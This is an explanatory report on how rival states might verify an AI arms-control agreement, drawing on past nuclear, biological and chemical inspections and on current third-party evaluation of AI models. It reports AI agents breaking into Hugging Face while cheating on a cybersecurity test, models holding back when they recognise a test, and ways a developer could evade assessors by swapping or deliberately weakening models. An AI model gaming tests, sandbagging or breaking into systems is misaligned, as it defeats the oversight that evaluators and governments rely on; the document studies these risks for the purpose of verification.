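### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, chiefly reactor fuel at the Al-Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. It found the fuel where it should have been. Elsewhere, Iraq was building equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb, including giant electromagnets of a kind the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

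The secret came out because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons programmes and admit inspectors. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, which draws on the inspector David Kay, Iraq still stated on 19 April that it had no forbidden nuclear material, and eight days later admitted only to a peaceful research programme and what the IAEA already knew about. The first inspection team had about 35 people, one member recalls in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States.

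Iraqi crews had buried the enrichment equipment, dug it up again and driven it from site to site. The second inspection team traced it to military camps and was refused entry several times. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), guards held the inspectors at the front gate of one camp while a convoy left by the back, and the inspectors photographed the convoy as Iraqis fired warning shots.

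More came out in August 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then led UN inspectors to a large store of documents on a farm. Iraq also admitted to a crash plan to extract bomb material from its declared reactor fuel. The IAEA reported that year that the plan would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation", that war damage had stopped it, and that Iraq had not diverted any of the declared fuel. The pre-war inspectors had therefore been right about the fuel, but their finding gave almost no indication of whether Iraq was building a bomb.

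### North Korea in 1992 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA went into North Korea mindful of its failure in Iraq. North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992, and the IAEA began inspections that month to verify that the declaration was correct and assess whether it was complete. North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

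IAEA inspectors in North Korea wiped dust from the equipment and took samples of the waste. The North Koreans allowed this because they "didn't know what we could learn", an inspector recalls in the PNNL interviews. Separating plutonium removes americium, which then builds up again at a known rate as one form of plutonium decays. The ratio between the two in a speck of dust therefore shows when the plutonium was last separated, and dust of several ages means that plutonium was separated on several occasions. The analyses showed several separations, according to the United Nations, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had presented as its product.

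The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures that North Korea had not declared. Inspectors recognised them as waste sites because they had seen one of similar design in Iraq. The IAEA could say that undeclared plutonium should exist, but not whether there were grams or kilograms of it. North Korea refused access to the two sites, and the dispute led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, which exchanged energy aid for a freeze.

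In this case, checking the declared plutonium exposed an omission because it had passed through the same equipment as the undeclared plutonium. A server rack in a declared hall has no such link to one hidden in a warehouse. A declared model might be linked to an undeclared one if State B had trained it on the undeclared model's answers, but no test for this is as reliable as measuring the decay of plutonium.

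According to PNNL, the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that the IAEA's governing board approved in 1997, grew out of experience in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa. South Africa had built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed this in 1993, according to an inspection participant's account from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023). A state that accepts the protocol must declare uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make enrichment parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice and take environmental samples.

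The protocol requires states to declare more, so a state with a secret programme has to make more false declarations. A state that hides an enrichment plant, for example, must now also give a false account of the workshop that made its parts. States A and B could copy this by declaring chip purchases, large new power connections and data-centre construction along with their training runs. But the protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have brought it into force, North Korea has not.

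### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was bound by it from 1975. Its yearly declarations, which began in 1987, covered civilian and defensive work but left out an offensive programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, whose cover was making medicines and vaccines.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had already caused one accident visible to outsiders. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, while American officials suspected an accident with a weapon. Western scientists argued about the cause through the 1980s, because meat can carry anthrax and nobody could visit to check.

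The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had run a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. British and American experts toured four sites in January 1991 and left suspicious, though their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson could not interview the families of the Sverdlovsk victims until after that admission. The team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and published a map of their locations in 1994, fifteen years after the accident.

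Of the older cases, this one is the most like AI. The same fermenters can grow a vaccine or a weapon, just as the same chips can train a medical model or an attack tool, so photographs and even guided tours do little to show which is being made. Someone who had worked on the programme could say what the equipment was for.

### Syria from 2013 to the present

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals Syria shipped out in 2014.

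From 2014, the OPCW doubted that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons. Its inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues and closed seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). SNHR, a Syrian human-rights group, records that Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024. So for a decade, inspectors knew that the declaration was incomplete but could not find the missing weapons.

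After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites, arranged interviews with former weapons scientists and handed over boxes of documents. The OPCW now had information on more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared. Its teams visited more than 20, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the bombs were the type that hit two towns in 2017, and the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026).

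Inspectors never certified the old Syrian government's chemical weapons declaration, but Assad kept the weapons, and his forces used sarin again in 2017. In Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, Fernando Arias, then the head of the OPCW, describes the government's attempt to mislead inspectors as unsuccessful, which is only half right.

The search for Syria's undeclared chemical weapons is still going on. In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two stores and the hidden munitions to its declaration, and in August the OPCW observed the destruction of 42 bombs. In early November a team found equipment that had probably been involved in making or using chemical weapons, according to the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Even a willing government may never be able to complete its declaration. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records,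 Israel bombed known stockpiles, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after the new authorities had reported the site. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW does not expect the declaration to be 100% accurate.

### Following the chips

A hidden data centre would leave no dust for inspectors to detect, but it would need chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and treating the search for secret buildings as secondary, mainly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research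 group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

Inspectors would start by counting existing chips, then monitor them with cameras and repeat visits. They could begin now if the host let them in. A more advanced method would check each chip's location by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the server. But the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have a chip somewhere else reply in its place.

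Small gaps in a chip inventory matter. Suppose factory and customs records show that State B has acquired 2 million AI chips, and its declarations account for 1.96 million, including broken and retired ones. The missing 40,000 are only 2% of the total and may be a counting error, but at 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

If State B makes its own chips, it also controls the factory's records, so State A would want inspectors at the gate. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Chips are easier to smuggle past a guard than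 missiles because a chip fits in a pocket, but moving 40,000 of them with their servers would still take many trucks.

### Power, satellites and inspections

Satellites work best against the largest sites, such as a cluster of 100,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips uses only about as much power as a factory, and if a state split those chips among ten sites, each would use about as much as a hospital. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American think tank RAND, treats satellite images as a supplement to better methods, partly because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of plant. The paper adds that hiding a site in this way takes more contractors, who might talk.

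Inspectors can visit a suspect building once something has pointed them to it. They can also visit declared data centres during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Once a data centre is finished, State B could still carry out an undeclared run on declared chips. To rule this out, inspectors would estimate how much computing the chips could have done and subtract the work that State B can account for.

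The subtraction has to be accurate. A hall with 40,000 chips can perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors working from electricity meters can estimate the total only to within 20%, they could be off by 10^26 operations, which is enough to hide a whole declarable run.

### People who know

In the Soviet case and much of the Iraqi one, the evidence came from insiders who revealed the secret. Training a large AI model also involves many insiders. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies named for three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

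If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Both the 1% figure and the independence are invented for illustration. A government that planned to cheat would choose people with much less than a 1% chance of reporting it, watch them, and tell the rest a cover story. It would also need fewer people if AI systems wrote most of the code.

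A formal whistleblower programme could improve the odds of finding what a state did not declare. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, since an engineer can't report a false declaration without knowing what it contains. Staff would also meet inspectors in person regularly, so that a meeting would not single anyone out. State B seems unlikely to agree to this for its military laboratories. Its rival can still spy on them without its consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

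### Six layers and what they would catch

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six "layers" for verifying activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months. A complete layer must confirm that declared work happened as declared and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no large group of undeclared chips exists. In principle, any one layer could confirm all of this, and the others would provide backup.

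| Layer | What it would catch | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False accounts of a training run, and undeclared work. Locked chips would also refuse forbidden work at a hidden site | Not ready. Existing features can probably be hacked, and millions of chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Not ready. The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
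| Sensors for power and other physical signs, with partial re-running of declared work | Spare capacity in a declared hall, and results that inspectors cannot reproduce | Not ready. The analysis has unsolved problems and wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a hidden site | Usable soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Usable soon, if interviewees lie badly |
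| National intelligence | Any violation, without the suspect's cooperation | In use, but other states cannot easily check the evidence |

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of the four checks and will pick the easiest. If a regime has a 95% chance of catching each of three kinds of violation and a 10% chance of catching the fourth, its chance of catching a cheating state is close to 10%.

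Undeclared chips are the most likely weak point, and the six layers are not fully independent in detecting them. The first three could cover a hidden site only by tracking each chip from the factory or by locking chips so that they cannot do forbidden work, and both methods depend on knowing where chips come from. Chips that State B bought or made before the agreement have no locks and may have no reliable records, and one secret factory would defeat all three layers. Baker and colleagues partly concede this, noting that locks need an earlier phase to find factories, and perhaps older clusters, by less technical means. State A would therefore rely on informants and spies, much as governments did in the 1980s.

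The proposals are also at an early stage. The working paper has not had formal peer review, though its authors checked their findings in 18 expert interviews, and no one has yet seriously tried to break most of the technology. Scher and Thiergart separately concluded that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research. They were more hopeful about what inspectors could do with enough physical access, and estimated that one design for a tamper-resistant monitor, fitted beside existing chips, would take less than two years to develop and test.

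These methods do little to verify the rule that keeps certain models from the armed forces of States A and B. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, but a ministry can run a finished copy on a few. Baker and colleagues expect power sensors to miss activity that small, and few people would have to know about the work. Chip features or network taps might show that a model never left an approved data centre, if engineers could make them secure.

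### What sixty years of treaties contain

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought about 60 people together for two days to see what designers of an AI agreement might learn from its database of arms-control agreements. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states had the parties inspect each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used such inspectors 47.4% of the time.

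They explain this by saying that mutual visits are manageable between two states but not among a hundred, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. The international bodies also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. For AI, the authors propose a new organisation that would continuously watch power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, since states have been reluctant to demand them. The authors also point out that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at an AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

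In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues used 31 agreements from the same database to examine whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. They scored each agreement from 0 to 100 on six features: how many verification mechanisms it has, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspectors are independent, whether inspections start automatically, what it provides on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence), and how many stages of a weapon's life it covers.

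START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.69, followed by its successor New START at 56.84. The treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk scored 53.74, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions, which Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. Washington and Moscow each had the power to demand strict checks and an equal interest in them.

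The researchers chose to give weights of 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, 1.5 each to automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life, and less to the other two criteria. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. More weight on independent inspectors, for example, would favour treaties with an international inspectorate over START I, where the parties inspected each other. Because the scores depend on these choices, they are less precise than their decimals suggest. They also measure only what a treaty provides for, and nobody has shown that a treaty with 58 points catches more cheating than one with 36.

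All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, and all seven that ban concealment, are in treaties between two states, a finding that does not depend on any weighting. States A and B could write such a clause for data centres by requiring each side to announce any computing site above, say, 10 megawatts before construction starts. If State A's satellites then found an unannounced hall of that size, State A would have to prove only that the building held computers and drew more than 10 megawatts, not what the chips inside were doing.

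## How to run an independent capability assessment

Even with a complete list of State B's data centres and training runs, State A would not know how well State B's models can attack a network. To find out, somebody has to run the models and count the successful attacks. Government institutes and nonprofit groups already test companies' models this way, and their experience is the best available guide to how rival states might do it.

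### Tests before release

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems over the next two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some developers gave it access to models before release. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its June 2024 release and shared the results with its American counterpart, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. That year the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates.

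The British institute asks models expert questions, sets them longer written tasks and lets them act as agents in simulated computer networks. It usually runs each task ten times per model. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. It accepts that it may generally underestimate what models can do.

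One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. If States A and B had adopted this test, the model's 30% success rate would have been well over their 10% limit, although ten attempts give only a rough estimate. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-guarded one.

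### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing a finished model reveals little about how its developer made it or what other models the developer has. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders see more. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*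 (2026).

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of permanently stationing examiners in the largest banks. Unlike Anthropic, however, a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave.

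On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

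OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, due to start in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may speak with and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors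 but argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, and the published terms support that argument.

All these developers took part voluntarily. Outsiders have tested some models that the public could not use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. But these were companies' models, mostly built for sale, and none of the published results concerns a classified military system. The evidence shows that outsiders can measure what a willing developer's model can do, but it gives little idea of how a test would go in a state that wanted to hide something.

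### Choosing the assessors

Suppose Northgate Computing, the company in State A's sample registry entry, has retrained its model to be worse at network attacks. The original succeeded in 14% of attempts, so State A's armed forces are not allowed to have it. State A declares that the weakened version succeeds in 6% and wants to give it to the army technicians who maintain its networks. State B asks for an independent test before the handover.

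State B would want to send its own best hackers to test State A's model, because an amateur's failure to make the model attack a network is weak evidence that it can't. Those hackers probably work for State B's intelligence service, so State A would refuse to give them access to its computers. State A would prefer academics from a friendly country, but State B would suspect them of not trying.

AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, which shows what happens when the tested side controls this step. Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consultancy that it pays for the work and with which it already ran a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team. Even an assessor who takes no fee may depend on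 the tested side. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies provide the access and computing credits, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A company that disliked a report could stop providing them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, points out that in other industries an auditor's independence comes into doubt when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. An arms-control assessor with only two clients could never meet that standard. States A and B could instead pay several years' costs into a joint fund in advance, so that neither could cut off the money after a bad result.

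To choose the assessment team, each state could nominate ten experts, some from other countries, and strike up to five names from its rival's list without giving reasons. The secretariat would then randomly draw three of the remaining names from each list to form a team of six. Each state could keep out the people it feared most and would know that half the team came from its own list.

### Agreeing the tests

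The two states have to agree on the simulated network, the goal and what counts as an attempt. If State A wrote the test alone, Northgate could train the model to fail at those tasks while leaving similar skills intact. If State B wrote it alone, the simulated network might be so badly defended that almost any model would succeed, or it might copy State A's real military network, making the test a rehearsal for attacking that network.

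The two states could agree on the general design of the test and let the assessors build new versions that neither government sees. To set the difficulty, the assessors could first run each version on a model that anyone can download. Both states could repeat that trial themselves and object before the assessment if the test seemed too hard or too easy.

Long attacks are very sensitive to small differences in skill. Assume that an attack has 32 steps, that a model completes each with probability q, and that the steps are independent. The chance of completing the whole attack is

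P = q^32.

If q is 0.93, P is about 10%, which is the limit. If q is 0.90, P falls to about 3%, and if q is 0.95, it rises to about 19%. Slightly better software tools could therefore take a model from well below the limit to well above it. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry one. The assessors should still record how many steps each attempt completes, because a model that regularly reaches step 30 is close to finishing.

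The definition of an attempt matters as much. A model that succeeds in 3% of single tries would succeed in about 14% of attempts if each attempt allowed five tries (1 − 0.97^5). State A would want a short attempt with no restarts, and State B would point out that real attackers can start again as often as they like. The treaty text has to specify how many tries, how much time and how much computing each attempt allows.

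Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make test results informative outside the settings tested. States A and B avoid part of this problem by writing the test into the limit, so assessors only have to check whether the model passes. But a model could stay under 10% on the agreed attack and still be good at attacking a power station's control system.

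### Matching the tested model to the one in use

State A could submit a weak model for testing and give its army a better one. The assessors therefore need to take their copy from the same place the army will get its own, or from a military server once the model is in service.

State B would like to pick that server itself at short notice. State A would object that a list of servers amounts to a map of its military network. As a reasonable compromise, State A could seal a numbered list of servers in the registry, and the assessors could draw a number by lot on the day. The assessors would compare the hash of the model file on that server with the hash of the tested file, and State B would learn only whether the two matched. As with other short records, the seal would need a random number.

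If assessors can't access the file, they can compare behaviour by sending the same few thousand prompts to the tested model and the one in service, then checking whether word frequencies in the responses match. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical signatures among the methods for a moderately demanding audit. Signatures can expose a crude swap, but State A could route the prompts it recognises to the weaker model and everything else to the stronger one.

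The assessors also have to examine the tools and computing budget used with the model. An army might connect an unchanged model file to a library of attack software and run it for ten times as long. The file's hash would still match, but the system could do far more. State A should therefore declare the tools and computing budget, and the assessors should test with at least those.

### Setting access and elicitation

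Assessors who have access only through an interface send prompts and read the answers, much as customers do. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model failed for these assessors, with the tools and time they had. State A would prefer this arrangement because it reveals the least. State B should at least insist on testing a version without the training and filters that make commercial models refuse dangerous requests, because an army would remove them.

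Assessors can make a stronger claim if they can read a model's internal reasoning and fine-tune it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but developers often hide the raw version from customers. The raw version can show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, because a tool was broken, or because it recognised the test and held back. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, may restore a skill that earlier training suppressed. This matters here because Northgate deliberately weakened its model. If the model still fails, the assessors can say that it stayed under 10% even after a stated amount of extra training.

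With the weights, the assessors can run the model on machines they control, as often as they like, and study its internal workings. Nobody can filter their prompts or switch models halfway through. Their findings apply to one exact file, and anyone with that file's hash can check whether the same file is in service. State A would worry most about this kind of access because anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the assessors would probably have to work in a guarded room in State A. They could not tell from the weights whether Northgate has another, stronger model.

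Checking claims about a model's history requires assessors on site during training. They could confirm that the run used the declared compute, that Northgate didn't teach the model to fail the agreed attack, and that no stronger version came out of the same run. They would depend heavily on staff who felt free to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them said they believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A treaty would have to expressly forbid punishing staff for talking to assessors. Being on site also doesn't guarantee the other kinds of access, as METR's exclusion from Anthropic's model designs shows.

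The assessors' effort matters as much as their access. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the best software tools in late 2024 raised models' average success on a standard set of programming problems by almost 40%. On the institute's 32-step attack, increasing a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%. A state that controlled elicitation in a test of its own model could keep the score low by limiting the model's tools and tokens.

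State B could make the opposite mistake and train the model too much. Its experts might turn almost any capable model into a good attacker this way, and the result would then reflect their work more than Northgate's. The agreement needs to limit the assessors to roughly what State A's army could do quietly for itself. States A and B might allow 100 million tokens per attempt, any tools the assessors choose, and 10^23 operations of fine-tuning. That much fine-tuning is about 0.04% of the compute that went into the original model, and 1,000 chips could do it in three days.

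### Running and recording the tests

State A would want its officials in the room to make sure nobody copies the weights. But an official who can read the screens will learn the tasks, and Northgate could then train its next model to fail them. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the audited company from observing or influencing the tests, and using a secure environment to stop the auditors from taking anything out. State A's guards could search people and equipment at the door, then leave the assessors to work alone inside.

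The assessors also need enough time and machines. Suppose they make 200 attempts under each of three sets of conditions, and each attempt takes ten hours. If they run 50 attempts at once, all 600 take five days without a break. Running only five at once would take fifty days, and State A could cause that delay by supplying too few machines. The agreement should therefore include a fixed allocation of machines.

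Three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and had only six days in total on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review in that time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of them described as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

Assessors should also write rules before the test for handling attempts that go wrong. If the simulated network crashes at step 20, State A will want to count the attempt as a failure and State B will want to discard it. If assessors settled such cases after seeing the score, they could shift the result by several points. They should log every attempt, including those they discard, with the prompts, tools, tokens used and last step completed.

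Each evening the team could compute a hash of that day's log and deposit it in the registry. This would prevent State A from later claiming that the assessors had rewritten the log, and the assessors from secretly omitting an embarrassing day. The full log should stay sealed because it would contain working instructions for a network attack.

The record should also include refusals. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested from OpenAI, what the company approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without good reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may. If State A refused to allow fine-tuning, the report could not state that the model complied with the limit.

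### Reporting the result

Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to Reuters. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical risks, still needs the company's permission to publish. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. A similar rule between states would keep almost every important finding unpublished, since nearly all of an army's models are for internal use.

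OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That makes sense for a security hole in a product, but in an arms-control test the delay would give State A time to replace the model before State B learned the result. Both governments should therefore receive the report at the same time. State A could check a draft for factual errors beforehand, if the assessors were present and the draft left out the scores.

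Making State B the sole editor would be no safer. It could publish the worst figure without the conditions that produced it, or release details that help criminals find and use Northgate's model. The assessors should write the report, and any of them who disagrees should be able to add a dissent. If State A demands a redaction, the assessors should mark the gap and say whether the missing material affected their conclusion. METR attached a statement of this kind to its report on the four companies.

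In the invented case, the team reports three results for the weakened model:

| Conditions | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| State A's own prompts and tools | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Assessors' tools and 100 million tokens per attempt | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| The same, after the permitted fine-tuning | 26 of 200 | 13% |

The first row matches State A's declaration very closely. Under the agreed ceiling on elicitation, the last row determines the outcome, so State A's army may not have the model. The report identifies the model file by its hash and specifies that the result lapses if anyone retrains the model or gives it stronger tools. State A replies that its declared figure was accurate for the conditions it used.

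### Four levels of assurance

Whether State B should believe such a report depends on how well the assessors could have detected deception. Brundage and colleagues use this standard to sort audits of AI companies into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it would miss | Cost and readiness |
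|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly through an interface | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some access to model internals, samples of logs and staff interviews | Negligence, and favourable results picked out from many | Undeclared training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
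| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undeclared runs | Tampered chips or monitoring equipment, and collusion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Tricks that no designer of the system foresaw | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

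Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's place at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2. It began in October 2026, somewhat later than Brundage and colleagues estimated for that level. The test of Northgate's model would also come close to AAL-2. The assessors could fine-tune the model and check which file was in service, but they could not see the rest of State A's computing.

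AAL-3 would probably not satisfy State B either. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party that expected the audited side to exploit any opening would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. A military rival is such a party. They describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify cooperation on AI safety.

Auditors at AAL-4 cannot assume that any machine supplied by the audited side reports accurately. If they read training logs on State A's computers, for example, State A could alter the program that writes the logs. If they checked that program, State A could alter the chip it runs on. The chips would therefore have to produce cryptographic proof of what they had run, and engineers would need mathematical proofs that the logging software did only what it should. Inspectors would destroy sample chips to look for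 tampering, and other teams would try to defeat the whole arrangement to find its weak points before a cheater did.

Engineers have built parts of this technology but not a complete working system. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system of protected chips that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only with small models that were not in real use. Accounting for all of a company's computing remains technically difficult. There are also too few people to staff the assessments, since AAL-4 calls for several teams that share no tools or suppliers, and many of the qualified experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-4 infeasible today, and their date of late 2027 for achieving it is more a hope than a forecast.

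They also designed all four levels for companies. An AAL-4 audit of Northgate could establish which models the company had trained and where it had sent them. To learn which models State A's soldiers were running, the auditors would need the same access to military servers, including those State A had left off its numbered list.

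## How to judge a gap between declared and observed capability

Suppose assessors get onto a military server in State A and find a model that State A has registered. State A declared that the model succeeds in exactly 10% of attempts at the agreed network attack, the most the agreement allows. The assessors copy the model and try the attack ten times as a quick check, and it succeeds three times. A gap like this can arise in at least seven ways, most of which involve no deceit, though State B will be tempted to announce that State A lied.

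| Cause of the gap | Innocent or guilty | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Innocent | More attempts |
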